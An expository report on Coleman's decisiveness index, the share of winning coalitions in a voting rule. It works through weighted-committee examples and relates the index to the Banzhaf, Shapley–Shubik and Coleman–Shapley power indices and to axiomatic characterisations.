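# The decisiveness index: measuring a voting body's power to act

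## What does the decisiveness index count?

The decisiveness index measures how easily a voting body can pass a proposal under its own rules. It is the share, from 0 to 1, of all possible groups of yes voters that would be enough to pass the proposal. The index is close to 0 when almost any disagreement blocks a proposal. The sociologist James Coleman introduced it in 1968 as the power of a collectivity to act. Researchers have since computed it for the UN Security Council, the International Monetary Fund and the Council of the European Union, whose voting rules are themselves negotiated.

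Petróczy and Csató (2026), in *Voting Power in the Council of the European Union*, use a committee of three members who hold 4, 2 and 1 votes. We refer to each member by its number of votes. Each member either votes yes or does not, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible groups of yes voters, including the one in which nobody votes yes. The quota is the number of votes a proposal needs.

| Members voting yes | Votes | Quota 3 | Quota 4 | Quota 5 | Quota 6 | Quota 7 |
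|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | 0 | – | – | – | – | – |
| {1} | 1 | – | – | – | – | – |
| {2} | 2 | – | – | – | – | – |
| {2, 1} | 3 | wins | – | – | – | – |
| {4} | 4 | wins | wins | – | – | – |
| {4, 1} | 5 | wins | wins | wins | – | – |
| {4, 2} | 6 | wins | wins | wins | wins | – |
| {4, 2, 1} | 7 | wins | wins | wins | wins | wins |
| **Winning groups** | | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| **Share of the eight** | | 62.5% | 50% | 37.5% | 25% | 12.5% |

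With these weights, exactly one group has each total from 0 to 7, so raising the quota by one vote removes exactly one group from the count. In other bodies, the same increase may remove many groups or none, but it can never add one.

The five columns also describe five quite different committees. At quota 4, member 4 can pass any motion alone, and the other two members' votes make no difference. At quota 5, member 4 needs the vote of either member 1 or member 2. At quota 6, member 4 needs member 2, and member 1's vote never makes any difference. At quota 7, all three members must vote in favour.

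### From the example to a definition

Game theorists call any set of members a coalition, whether or not its members have an agreement. Here the coalition is everyone who votes yes on a given proposal, as Freixas and Pons explain in *Decisiveness indices are semiindices*. Members who abstain are not part of it. *Decisiveness of Decisive Symmetric Games* (Carreras, Freixas and Puente, 2011) counts an abstention as support for the status quo, just like a no vote.

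A winning coalition is one that carries the proposal, and every other coalition loses. A simple game is a yes-or-no voting rule given as a list of winning coalitions, where adding members to a winning coalition never makes it lose. Most authors also require that the coalition of all members wins and that the empty coalition loses. Polyméris and Riquelme (2013), in *On the Complexity of the Decisive Problem in Simple, Regular and Weighted*, omit that requirement and so admit two degenerate rules, one that passes everything and one that passes nothing. The stricter definition is more convenient here.

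Many simple games are weighted rules. Each member has a weight, and a coalition wins if its members' weights add up to at least the quota q. The usual shorthand is [q; w1, ..., wn], so the committee above at quota 5 is [5; 4, 2, 1].

With n members, each of them in or out, there are 2^n coalitions. The decisiveness index, with the symbol δ, is

δ = (number of winning coalitions) / 2^n.

The formula uses only the list of winning coalitions, so it applies equally well to voting rules that no single set of weights can express. One example is the EU Council's rule, which sets one requirement for the number of states in favour and another for their population.

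When every member has one vote, one can count winning coalitions by size. Carreras, Freixas and Puente take a nine-member jury that acquits if at least five jurors vote not guilty. Of the 2^9 = 512 coalitions, 256 have at least five members, so δ is 0.5. If the law changes so that four votes suffice, the 126 coalitions of four also win, and δ rises to 382/512, or 0.7461. This raises the defendant's chance of acquittal by almost half, if each juror is equally likely to vote either way.

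Members "lean neither way" if each votes yes or no with probability 1/2, independently of the others. In the three-member committee, any particular outcome, such as the members with weights 4 and 1 voting yes and the member with weight 2 voting no, then has probability 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8. In a body of n members, every coalition has probability 2^-n of being the set of yes voters. Summing this over the winning coalitions gives their number divided by 2^n, which is δ. The decisiveness index is therefore also the probability that a proposal passes when all members vote this way. For [5; 4, 2, 1], it is 3/8.

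Leech (2002), in *The Use of Coleman's Power Indices to Inform the Choice of Voting*, interprets the coin-toss assumption as a statement about rights, since each member is free to vote either way and an analysis of the rule alone should not guess which. Nobody believes that delegates actually vote by tossing coins, and critics have strongly questioned whether a figure built on that assumption helps predict what a real council will do.

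### How high and how low it can go

Under the unanimity rule, only the coalition of all members wins. That is one of 2^n coalitions, so δ = 2^-n. With three members, δ is 12.5%, as shown in the last column of the table. With ten members, it is 1 in 1,024.

The opposite extreme is a rule that lets any one member act for the group. Leech cites Coleman's example of raising a fire alarm, which any member can decide to do alone. Only the empty coalition loses, so δ = 1 − 2^-n. No simple game can have a δ outside these two extremes, because the full coalition always wins and the empty one always loses.

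Vetoes pull the index down in a way that is easy to bound. A veto member is one who belongs to every winning coalition, so that nothing passes without it. Suppose there are k of them. Every winning coalition contains all k, and only the remaining n − k members are free to be in or out, which leaves at most 2^(n−k) winning coalitions. Dividing by 2^n gives

δ ≤ 2^-k.

Under [6; 4, 2, 1], the committee has two veto members, those with 4 and 2 votes, and δ equals the cap of 1/4 because those two can pass a motion on their own. Under [5; 4, 2, 1], only the member with 4 votes has a veto, and δ is 3/8, below the cap of 1/2, because that member still needs another member's votes.

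The bound does not depend on the size of the body. With five veto members, δ is at most 1/32, about 3%, whether the body has six members or six hundred, and however lenient the rule is towards everyone else. A body can also have a low δ without any veto members. In a nine-member body that needs eight votes to act, no one has a veto, but only 10 of the 512 possible coalitions win, just under 2%.

### Opposite coalitions

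Much of the rest follows from pairing each coalition with its complement, meaning the members who are not in it. The 2^n coalitions form 2^(n−1) such pairs. In most pairs, under most rules, one side wins and the other loses. But both sides may win, or both may lose. If a is the number of pairs in which both win and b the number in which both lose, then there are 2^(n−1) + a − b winning coalitions, and

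δ = 1/2 + (a − b)/2^n.

A rule is proper if two coalitions with no common member can never both win. Then a = 0, and δ is at most 1/2. A rule is strong if two complementary coalitions can never both lose. Then b = 0, and δ is at least 1/2. A rule is decisive if it is both proper and strong, which means that exactly one of any coalition and its complement wins. Every decisive rule therefore has δ = 1/2.

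A great deal else can be true of it. At quota 4 the committee is decisive, since whichever side has member 4 wins, and it is a dictatorship. The nine-member jury with five votes to acquit is decisive too, and there all the members are equal. Polyméris and Riquelme give a stranger case with seven members and seven subcommittees of three:

{1,2,3}, {2,4,5}, {3,4,6}, {1,5,6}, {1,4,7}, {3,5,7}, {2,6,7}.

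A coalition wins if it contains a whole subcommittee. Any two subcommittees share exactly one member, so any two winning coalitions overlap. Counting by size from three members up to seven gives 7 + 28 + 21 + 7 + 1 = 64 winning coalitions out of 128, which is again half. The three members of a subcommittee can win, while some groups of four lose. The index has the same value for this arrangement, the dictator and the plain majority because it measures only how easily the body can pass something, not who can pass it.

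The committee remains proper but is no longer strong when the quota is above 4. At quota 5, {4} has four votes and {2, 1} has three, so neither can act. This one pair in which both coalitions lose lowers δ from 4/8 to 3/8. An even-numbered body under simple majority can also deadlock in a tie. With four equal members, three must agree, so a two-two split decides nothing and δ is 5/16.

A quota of 3 has the opposite problem. Member 4 wins alone, and members 2 and 1 win together. The rule is improper because two disjoint coalitions can both win, and δ rises to 5/8. Member 4 could approve a grant, the other two could cancel it, and member 4 could then restore it. Polyméris and Riquelme cite the standard textbook objection that disjoint winning coalitions permit contradictory decisions, and many authors consider only proper rules for that reason. Leech considers this restriction "little more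 than a bad habit" inherited from games in which the winners divide a single prize.

Whether the objection holds depends on whether the losing side can bring the reverse proposal under the same rule. It can with the grant, so the objection holds there, but not with the fire alarm, because nobody can un-ring the bell. A jury that acquits on four votes is like the fire alarm. Its rule is formally improper, because four jurors and the other five both form winning coalitions, but the rule decides only whether to acquit. Five jurors who want a conviction cannot use it to convict, and they need a sixth to block the acquittal.

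That requirement of six is an example of a dual rule. A coalition wins under the dual if it can block under the original, that is, if its complement loses under the original. Each winning coalition of the dual therefore corresponds to one losing coalition of the original, so the two values of δ always add up to 1. For the jury, 382 coalitions can acquit and 130 can block an acquittal, and 382 + 130 = 512. Unanimity and "any one member suffices" are duals of each other. In the committee, quota 3 and quota 5 are duals, with δ values of 62.5% and 37.5%, and quota 4 is its own dual, as is every decisive rule.

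Quotas 3 and 5 show why a separate index for the whole body is useful. The Shapley–Shubik index, a common measure of individual power, is the share of all orderings of the members in which a given member turns the growing coalition into a winning one. Petróczy and Csató compute it as 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 for the members with weights 4, 2 and 1 at quota 3, and the values are the same at quota 5. Yet if every member votes by coin toss, the committee passes on average five proposals in eight at quota 3 and three in eight at quota 5.

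For weighted rules, the value of δ determines the type of rule. A weighted rule with δ above 1/2 is improper, one with δ of exactly 1/2 is decisive, and one with δ below 1/2 is proper but can deadlock. This works because a weighted rule cannot have both a coalition and complement that each reach the quota q and another coalition and complement that each fall short. The first pair requires a total weight of at least 2q, and the second requires a total below 2q.

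The inference fails for rules that are not weighted. *Dimension, Egalitarianism and Decisiveness of European Voting Systems* (Carreras, Freixas and Magaña, 2016) describes a body of four members, here called a, b, c and d, in which a coalition wins if it contains both a and b or both c and d. The coalitions {a, b} and {c, d} both win, so the rule is improper. But {a, c} and {b, d} both lose, as do {a, d} and {b, c}, so δ = 1/2 + (1 − 2)/16 = 7/16, which is below one half. If {a, c} also wins, δ becomes 1/2, although the rule is still not decisive. Every decisive rule has δ = 1/2, but δ = 1/2 guarantees decisiveness only for weighted rules.

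### Origin and names

The measure first appeared in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act* (Coleman 1968), a paper for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Coleman wanted to measure the formal power that a constitution gives to a legislature and to its members, and to base the measure on taking action instead of sharing out a prize. Nearly everyone cites the version published in 1971 in the collection *Social Choice*. According to Leech, other authors cited it widely but rarely used it.

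Francesc Carreras, a mathematician at the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya, gave the measure its present name in *A decisiveness index for simple games* (2005), which treats it as a measure of "agility" for every simple game and works out its mathematical properties. Carreras and two co-authors later explained that the motive was a tension in the design of voting systems. Parliaments and town councils mostly favour speed, while supranational organisations tend to protect minorities and accept a good deal of inertia as a result. Putting both kinds of body on one scale lets a designer see how much inertia a given protection adds.

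The same fraction goes by several names. Leech keeps Coleman's phrase and writes A for it. Others abbreviate "Coleman power of a collectivity to act" to CPCA. *Average Weights and Power in Weighted Voting Games* (2019) uses "Coleman efficiency index", and Hosli, Plechanovová and Kaniovski (2018), in *Vote Probabilities, Thresholds and Actor Preferences*, call it the efficiency of a voting body. "Efficiency" is an unfortunate choice, because in the theory of power indices it usually means that the members' powers add up to a fixed total. Barua, Chakravarty and Roy (2009), in *A Note on the Carreras-Coleman Decisiveness Index*, credit both originators. Carreras uses "structural decisiveness" in his own papers when he needs to distinguish the coin-toss case from versions with other probabilities.

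The word "decisive" is more confusing than any of these. Freixas and Pons use "decisiveness index" for a different quantity: the probability that a given voter's own vote settles the outcome, under some assumption about how likely each coalition is. Their examples include the Shapley–Shubik index and the Banzhaf index, which assumes that the other members vote by tossing fair coins. An index of this kind gives one number per member, whereas δ is one number for the whole body.

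All decisive rules have the same δ. Carreras, Freixas and Puente admit in a footnote that "decisive" and "decisiveness" are easy to confuse. They keep both words, partly because "decisiveness" is shorter than Coleman's phrase and partly because, among proper rules, the decisive ones are exactly those with the highest index. Polyméris and Riquelme instead use "decisiveness" for the yes-or-no property of being a decisive rule.

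In this report, "decisiveness index" always means δ, the share of all coalitions that win. "Decisive" describes only a rule under which exactly one of any two complementary coalitions wins. A member is critical to a winning coalition if the coalition would lose without them. The Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik indices, which measure individual power, are always referred to by name.

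## How is a body's power to act tied to the power of its members?

Coleman designed the decisiveness index together with two indices for individual members. He intended all three as alternatives to the Shapley–Shubik index, which he thought unsuited to most voting bodies.

### Coleman's case against the Shapley–Shubik index

Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed their index in 1954. They took it from the Shapley value, a formula for dividing what a group earns together among its members. As Abe (2026), in *Self-Duality and Transfer in Voting Games*, sets out, member i's index is a sum over every coalition that loses without i and wins once i joins. A coalition of s members adds

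s! (n − s − 1)! / n!

to the sum. This fraction is the share of all orderings of the n members in which exactly that coalition comes before i.

In the committee [5; 4, 2, 1], member 4 can make the coalitions {2}, {1} and {2, 1} win by joining them. The coalition {2} adds 1/6 because only one of the six orderings has member 2 first and member 4 second, and {1} adds 1/6 for the same reason. The coalition {2, 1} adds 2/6 because members 2 and 1 can come before member 4 in either order. Member 4's index is therefore 2/3.

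Coleman objected to these unequal weights because whether a motion passes depends on who votes yes, not on the order in which they vote. He therefore counted each coalition once. The Shapley–Shubik weights become more unequal as the body grows. With nine members, the formula adds 1/9 for a swing in which all eight others have already voted yes, but only 1/630 for a swing in which a particular group of four others have already voted yes.

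His other objection concerned what the members vote on. The Shapley value presupposes a fixed sum that the winners divide, and the index is the share each member can expect. But most collective decisions are actions, such as passing a law or providing a public good. As Leech summarises Coleman's point, the action itself fixes the consequences for every member, so the winners have nothing to bargain over. There is then no reason for the members' powers to add up to a constant. Coleman allowed for exceptions, such as a party convention, where the delegations that back the winning candidate may well share out the offices that follow.

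Later writers call the two notions power as influence and power as a prize. *On subgame consistency of the Shapley-Shubik power index* (Haimanko, 2025) lists further doubts about using orderings to measure influence. A ballot may be secret or simultaneous, some members may never support the proposal, and members in an open vote have a reason to compete for the pivotal position. The Shapley-Shubik values also always sum to one, so three equal members get 1/3 each under both simple majority and unanimity, although each decides the outcome less often under unanimity.

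Leech wrote in 2002 that nobody seemed to have answered Coleman properly, but there are partial answers. One dates from the early 1960s, before Coleman's paper. The index comes out the same if everyone votes no and the pivot is the member whose vote makes defeat certain, so the orderings don't have to assume that everyone votes yes. Much more recently, Haimanko derived the index without assuming that the powers add up to 1. He replaced that assumption with a consistency condition for rules without veto members: a member's power should equal the average of its powers in the rules that result when each member in turn becomes inactive. The fixed total then follows from the derivation. This doesn't explain why order should matter when a body only says yes or no, and on that point Coleman's objection still looks sound.

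### Power to prevent and power to initiate

Coleman defined two measures of a member's power, both based on its swings, the coalitions in which it is critical. The power to prevent action is the number of swings divided by the number of winning coalitions. The power to initiate action is the number of swings divided by the number of losing coalitions.

If all members vote by tossing coins, a member's power to prevent is the chance, given that a proposal has passed, that it would have failed without that member's yes. The power to initiate is the chance, given that a proposal has failed, that the member's yes would have made it pass. The two have the same numerator because every swing pairs a winning coalition with a losing one. For example, {4, 2} wins but would lose if member 2 left, and {4} loses but would win if member 2 joined.

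In the committee at quota 5, three coalitions win and five lose.

| Member | Swings | Power to prevent | Power to initiate | Banzhaf | Shapley–Shubik |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 3/3 = 1 | 3/5 | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/5 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/5 | 1/4 | 1/6 |

Member 4 belongs to every winning coalition, so its power to prevent is 1, as it is for any veto member. But it cannot pass a motion alone, and its power to initiate is 3/5. Only a dictator has a value of 1 for both powers.

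A fire alarm that any member can raise is the reverse case. Each member has one swing, the coalition in which it acts alone, so its power to initiate is 1 and its power to prevent is 1/(2^n − 1), where n is the number of members. In a building with nine people, each person's power to prevent is 1/511.

Coleman's other example is a group of farmers along a stream. Any one of them can pollute it, so the numbers are the same as for the fire alarm. Stopping the pollution would probably take a majority. With nine farmers, δ is 511/512 for polluting and 1/2 for stopping it. A single farmer's power to initiate is 1 for polluting but only 70/256, or about 27%, for stopping it. Coleman traced the difficulty of restraining public nuisances to this gap. The stream can end up dirty even if the farmers care at least as much about clean water as about their own convenience.

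Coleman also applied the measure to the way the United States makes law. A coalition can pass a bill with a majority in both houses and the president's signature, or with two thirds of both houses over the president's veto. He estimated that the override probably contributes .066 of the total, so this figure is not the power of the whole process. It must rest on some further assumption about how the votes fall, because a plain count of coalitions makes the override's share practically zero. If 435 representatives toss coins, two thirds of them vote yes less than once in a billion times.

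### The link to the Banzhaf index

The Banzhaf index looks at a swing without asking first whether the proposal passed. *The inverse problem for power distributions in committees* (2014) defines it as a member's swings divided by 2^(n−1), the number of coalitions that the other members can form. Write η for a member's swings and w for the number of winning coalitions, so that δ = w/2^n. Then

Banzhaf = η / 2^(n−1) = 2 × (η/w) × (w/2^n) = 2 × prevent × δ.

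With the 2^n − w losing coalitions in place of the winning ones, the same step gives

Banzhaf = 2 × initiate × (1 − δ).

Leech explains the factor 2 by a difference between the two models. Coleman lets all n members toss coins, while Banzhaf lets only n − 1 do so and asks what the remaining member could achieve. That member votes yes in only half of Coleman's cases, so the chance that it votes yes and is critical is half the Banzhaf index. For member 4, the identities give 2 × 1 × 3/8 = 3/4 and 2 × 3/5 × 5/8 = 3/4. For member 2, they give 2 × 1/3 × 3/8 = 1/4 and 2 × 1/5 × 5/8 = 1/4.

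Adding the reciprocals of Coleman's two indices gives w/η + (2^n − w)/η = 2^n/η, which is twice the reciprocal of the Banzhaf index. The Banzhaf index is therefore the harmonic mean of the two:

1/Banzhaf = ½ × (1/prevent + 1/initiate).

The harmonic mean of two numbers stays close to the smaller one. A veto member in a body that can hardly act has a tiny Banzhaf index because its power to prevent is 1 but its power to initiate is tiny.

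Because neither of Coleman's indices can exceed 1, the identities also imply that no member's Banzhaf index can exceed 2δ or 2(1 − δ). In a ten-member body under unanimity, δ is 1/1,024 and every member's Banzhaf index is 1/512. Any member can block a proposal, but a member's vote is unlikely to decide the outcome.

The relative versions of Coleman's two indices and Banzhaf's, which divide each member's figure by the sum over all members, give the same shares because the factors 2δ and 2(1 − δ) are the same for everyone and cancel. Many writers have concluded from these identities that Coleman's indices only restate Banzhaf's, but the absolute indices all coincide only when δ is 1/2. Leech replies that the absolute Banzhaf index has a clear meaning as the probability of a swing, whereas the divisor used for the relative index has no clear meaning.

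The committee's rules at quotas 3 and 5 are duals. Each member has the same number of swings under both (3, 1 and 1), so the Banzhaf indices are the same, as are the Shapley–Shubik indices. But at quota 3 five coalitions win and three lose, the reverse of quota 5, so Coleman's two indices trade places. At quota 3, member 4's power to initiate is 1 and its power to prevent is 3/5, so it can pass anything alone but cannot always block. At quota 5, it can block anything but cannot act alone. A government negotiating over a voting rule would care a good deal about which of these positions it was getting. The critics are right that anyone who has the Banzhaf indices and δ can work out Coleman's, but the Banzhaf indices are not enough without δ.

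Barua, Chakravarty and Roy (2007), in *On the Coleman Indices of Voting Power*, prove the relationship between the two indices and show that both have several attractive properties. Leech uses the two indices to describe the American veto in the International Monetary Fund, where more power to block decisions means less power to get them passed.

Members can change both δ and their own power by voting as a bloc. Coleman found that coalitions inside a body can raise or lower its power to act, depending on how restrictive their internal rules are. Suppose a body has five members and needs four votes to pass a motion. Then δ is 6/32, and each member's Banzhaf index is 1/4. Suppose three of the members then agree to vote together. If the bloc decides by majority, it votes yes half the time. The motion also needs a yes from at least one of the two outsiders, which happens three times in four,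 so δ doubles to 1/2 × 3/4 = 12/32. If the bloc votes yes only when all three members favor the motion, δ falls to 1/8 × 3/4 = 3/32.

In later work, which Leech describes, Coleman measured the power of a member of such a bloc by multiplying the member's power within the bloc by the bloc's power within the body. Under the majority agreement this is 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8, up from 1/4. Under the unanimity agreement it is 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16. A bloc that is less able to act than the body it belongs to thus weakens both its own members and the body.

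### What a body loses when one member always votes no

*A decisiveness index for simple games* also ties members' powers to δ without using Coleman's pair, by showing that 2δ is a potential for the Banzhaf index. Casajus and Huettner (2017), in *Resolution of Solutions and the Multilinear Extension of Cooperative Games*, define a potential as a number for each game such that a player's payoff equals the number with that player minus the number without. In voting, "without" means that the member's seat is empty and the quota is unchanged, which is the same as the member always voting no.

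The proof takes a few lines. Pair each coalition that lacks member i with the same coalition plus i. If the smaller one wins, so does the larger. Hence the winning coalitions with i outnumber the winning coalitions without i by exactly the number of swings, η. If u winning coalitions lack i, the total is w = 2u + η. Dividing by 2^n gives

δ = u/2^(n−1) + η/2^n.

The first term is the decisiveness index of the rule when i always votes no, because u of the 2^(n−1) coalitions of the others still win. The second term is half of i's Banzhaf index. Therefore

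Banzhaf index of i = 2 × (δ − δ when i always votes no).

If member 4 always votes no, the committee cannot pass anything, and the formula gives 2 × (3/8 − 0) = 3/4. If member 2 always votes no, only {4, 1} can still win, which is one of the four coalitions of the other two members, so the formula gives 2 × (3/8 − 1/4) = 1/4.

If a member always votes no or stops attending, the body's power to act, δ, falls by half of that member's Banzhaf index. If the member always votes yes, δ rises by the same amount. For example, if member 2 always votes yes, δ rises by 1/8, from 3/8 to 1/2, because member 4 can then pass anything. The Banzhaf index is the difference between δ when the member always votes yes and δ when the member always votes no, which for member 2 is 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4.

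### Dividing δ among the members

These drops do not add up to the body's power to act, so they can't be read as each member's contribution to it. In the committee they are 3/8, 1/8 and 1/8, which sum to 5/8, while δ is only 3/8. The sum is larger because a motion that needs both member 4 and member 2 counts toward both members' drops.

In 2019 André Casajus and Frank Huettner proposed the Coleman–Shapley index to remove the overlap. It applies the Shapley value to δ itself, which is reasonable because δ is a fixed amount to divide. The calculation starts with a committee in which everyone always votes no. Members then enter one at a time, and each votes by coin toss from then on. A member's index is the rise in δ when it enters, averaged over all orders of entry.

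| Order of entry | Member 4 adds | Member 2 adds | Member 1 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| 4, 1, 2 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| 2, 4, 1 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/8 |
| 1, 4, 2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0 |
| 2, 1, 4 | 3/8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 4 | 3/8 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | 5/24 | 2/24 | 2/24 |

Every row adds up to 3/8, so the averages do too. In *Generalized Coleman-Shapley indices and total-power monotonicity*, Haimanko (2019) defines the index so that the members' figures add up to 2δ, which doubles them to 5/12, 2/12 and 2/12. A dictator then has a power of 1, as under the Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik indices.

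Four axioms single out the index:

- **Anonymity:** relabelling the members only relabels their powers.
- **Null voter:** a member whose vote never changes the outcome has no power.
- **Transfer:** adding the same winning coalitions to two different rules changes the members' powers by the same amount in both.
- **Total:** the powers add up to δ, or to 2δ on the doubled scale.

The first three also hold for the Shapley–Shubik index, whose total is always 1. The committee example shows how the axioms determine each member's power. If a motion needs only members 4 and 2, δ is 1/4. Member 1 gets nothing by the null voter axiom, and the other two get 1/8 each by anonymity. Likewise, if a motion needs only members 4 and 1, they get 1/8 each and member 2 gets nothing. If a motion needs all three, δ is 1/8 and each gets 1/24. Under the committee's actual rule, a coalition wins if it contains {4,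 2} or {4, 1}. By the transfer axiom, each member's power under this rule is the sum of their powers under the two separate rules, minus their power under the rule that requires both pairs, which here is unanimity. Member 4 gets 1/8 + 1/8 − 1/24 = 5/24, and members 2 and 1 get 1/8 − 1/24 = 2/24 each.

Haimanko interprets the index as the probability that a member is pivotal, given that it is active. Each member is active with probability 1/2, and the active members declare their support in order of enthusiasm. Member 4 is pivotal in 2/3 of the orders when both other members are active, and in half of the orders when only one of them is. Both are active a quarter of the time, only member 2 another quarter, and only member 1 another quarter, so member 4's index is 1/4 × (2/3 + 1/2 + 1/2) = 5/12. If everyone is always active, the result is the Shapley–Shubik index.

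This brings back the orderings that Coleman wanted to eliminate. They matter less here, since they affect only how δ is divided, not its value. Still, anyone who accepts Coleman's argument that order is irrelevant has little reason to accept this particular division. Haimanko also concedes that the meaning of a sum of individual powers is less clear than the meaning of each power.

What the index offers in return is a total that moves with the body's power to act. The total of the Banzhaf indices does not:

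| Quota | δ | Total Banzhaf | Total Shapley–Shubik | Total Coleman–Shapley (doubled scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5/8 | 5/4 | 1 | 5/4 |
| 4 | 4/8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 3/8 | 5/4 | 1 | 3/4 |
| 6 | 2/8 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 7 | 1/8 | 3/4 | 1 | 1/4 |

When the quota goes from 4 to 5, a winning coalition disappears but the Banzhaf total rises. That total is the expected number of members who could change the outcome, so it measures how sensitive the rule is to the members' wishes. Haimanko argues that if individual powers are added up to estimate collective power, the total should never fall when more coalitions win. Haimanko considers indices that satisfy the transfer and anonymity axioms, are never negative, and give a dictator 1 and a null voter 0, and proves that the only ones with this property are the Coleman–Shapley index, its variants with another probability of being active, and mixtures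 of these.

The Coleman–Shapley index also splits each member's Banzhaf index into two parts: the member's own Coleman–Shapley power, and the Coleman–Shapley power the other members would lose, minus any they would gain, if this member always voted no. On the doubled scale, member 4 has 5/12 of its own. If it always voted no, members 2 and 1 would lose 2/12 each, so its Banzhaf index is 9/12. Member 2 has 2/12 of its own. If it always voted no, members 4 and 1 would both have to vote yes to pass anything and would have 3/12 each, so member 4 would lose 2/12 and member 1 would gain 1/12. Member 2's Banzhaf index is therefore 2/12 + 2/12 − 1/12 = 3/12. Its presence strengthens member 4 by giving it a second possible partner, and weakens member 1, which is no longer the only possible partner.

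## Which axioms single out the index?

The axioms behind the Coleman–Shapley index cannot justify δ, because one of them requires the members' powers to add up to δ. Someone who doubts that counting coalitions is the right way to measure a body's power to act needs an argument that derives the count from properties a good measure should have. Game theorists call this an axiomatic characterisation.

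Proving that a list of axioms singles out the index takes two steps. The first shows that the index has every property on the list, and the second, usually harder, shows that no other index does. Anyone who prefers a different measure then has to say which property they would give up. But the theorem does not establish that the properties are worth having, and it has no bearing on how delegates actually vote. A list of axioms can also simply restate the result. For example, "the index equals the number of winning coalitions divided by 2^n" is a single axiom that characterises δ but gives no independent reason to use it.

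Authors usually also check that their axioms are independent, meaning that none follows from the others. The standard method is to find, for each axiom, an index that violates it and satisfies all the rest. These indices are often more instructive than the theorem, since each is an example of what its axiom rules out.

### The published characterisations

*A decisiveness index for simple games* derives several characterisations of δ. According to Carreras, Freixas and Magaña, the paper also works out how the index behaves under the standard ways of combining rules. Barua and colleagues then proved that six equivalent collections of axioms each characterise the index, and that the axioms within each collection are independent. Petróczy and Csató credit the characterisation to Barua and colleagues.

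If each of the six lists of axioms holds for δ and for nothing else, the lists must be equivalent, so the task is to prove that each one singles out δ. Having six is useful because a reader who finds one list contrived may accept another, and because a critic who rejects δ must find something wrong with every list.

The link with the Banzhaf index nearly characterises δ by itself. Switching a member to always voting no lowers δ by half of that member's Banzhaf index, and a body whose members all vote no scores 0, so switching the members one at a time and adding up the losses gives δ. This argument will not persuade anyone who doubts the Banzhaf index, so a characterisation that does not mention individual power is also useful.

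### A derivation from four properties

Four simple properties lead to δ in a few lines. They are an illustration of the method, not a published axiom set.

- **Idle member:** adding a member whose vote never matters leaves the value unchanged.
- **Duality:** the values of a rule and its dual add up to 1.
- **Product:** if two bodies with no members in common must both agree, the value of the combined rule is the product of their two values.
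- **Transfer:** for two rules on the same members, the value of "either rule passes it" plus the value of "both rules pass it" equals the sum of the two rules' values.

δ has all four, and we have already seen why duality holds. An idle member doubles the number of winning coalitions and the number of all coalitions, so the fraction stays the same. When two bodies must both agree, each winning coalition of one can occur with each winning coalition of the other, so the counts multiply. And transfer is ordinary counting: if we add the sizes of two lists, we count the coalitions on both lists twice.

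We still need to show that no other index has the four properties. The proof starts with a rule under which member a decides alone. Like every decisive rule, it is its own dual, so duality gives it the value 1/2.

The next case is a rule that needs the consent of t particular members. If the body has no other members, we can treat it as t one-member bodies that must all agree, and the product property gives (1/2)^t, or 2^-t. The idle-member property extends this to larger bodies in which the other members' votes make no difference.

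Every other rule is a combination of rules that require everyone in some group to agree. A minimal winning coalition is a winning coalition that would lose if any member left. A coalition wins exactly when it contains a minimal winning coalition, so any rule has the form "all of these agree, or all of those agree, or...". Transfer lets us add the alternatives one at a time. The "both" term is easy to handle because requiring everyone in {a, b} and everyone in {a, c} is the same as requiring everyone in {a, b, c}.

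For a majority of three, the minimal winning coalitions are {a, b}, {a, c} and {b, c}, and each of them alone is worth 1/4. Combining {a, b} and {a, c} gives

1/4 + 1/4 − 1/8 = 3/8.

Adding {b, c} brings in another 1/4. The overlap is again unanimity of all three, since a coalition that contains {b, c} and also one of the other two pairs must contain everybody. The value is

3/8 + 1/4 − 1/8 = 1/2,

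and a direct count agrees, because four of the eight coalitions have at least two members. If S1, S2 and so on are the minimal winning coalitions, the general formula is

value = Σ 2^-|Si| − Σ 2^-|Si ∪ Sj| + Σ 2^-|Si ∪ Sj ∪ Sk| − ...

where |S| is the number of members in S, and the sums run over single coalitions, pairs, triples and so on. Mathematicians call this pattern inclusion–exclusion. For the majority of three it reads 3 × 1/4 − 3 × 1/8 + 1/8.

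The majority of three is a fairly easy example because it is a decisive rule, so duality alone gives its value of 1/2. The four-member rule under which {a, b} or {c, d} can pass a proposal is not decisive, and duality does not directly determine its value. Inclusion–exclusion gives 1/4 + 1/4 − 1/16 = 7/16, which matches the earlier count.

In *Characterization of the Shapley-Shubik Power Index Without the Efficiency Axiom*, Einy and Haimanko derive each member's individual power from an alternating sum of the same form. Only the starting value changes. When the unanimous consent of a group of t members is required, each of them gets 1/t instead of the 2^-t in the formula above. Einy and Haimanko also keep transfer as an axiom, but replace the requirement that all powers add up to 1 with a weaker one, that a gain for one member must mean a loss for another.

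### Three properties are enough

The idle-member property is unnecessary. Suppose a rule needs the consent of members a and b, and c and d are idle. We can divide the body into {a, c}, where a decides alone, and {b, d}, where b decides alone. Each half's rule is its own dual, even with the idle member included, so duality gives each half 1/2 and the product property gives the whole body 1/4. The same argument works for any number of members, so the four properties are not independent, unlike the properties in each of Barua and colleagues' six lists.

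Duality is also stronger than the derivation needs. The derivation uses it only for a rule under which one member decides alone, so the axiom "such a rule scores 1/2" could replace it. This weaker axiom is useful when only proper rules are allowed, as in the characterisation of the two indices in *Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf indices revisited* (2001). The dual of a proper rule is often improper, so full duality makes little sense in that setting, but the weaker axiom still does. The rest of the derivation also works there, because if all the winning coalitions of a rule overlap, they still overlap after some are removed from the list.

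### Treating yes and no alike

Without duality, the value of a rule under which one member decides alone can be any number from 0 to 1, and it can differ between members. For each choice of these numbers, the remaining properties give one index, which is the probability that a proposal passes if members vote independently and each votes yes with the probability given by their own number. Carreras, Freixas and Puente study this generalisation, which they call α-decisiveness. If the index must also ignore the members' names, they all share one number p, which can still be anything from 0 to 1. Duality fixes p at 1/2 and makes a separate axiom of equal treatment unnecessary.

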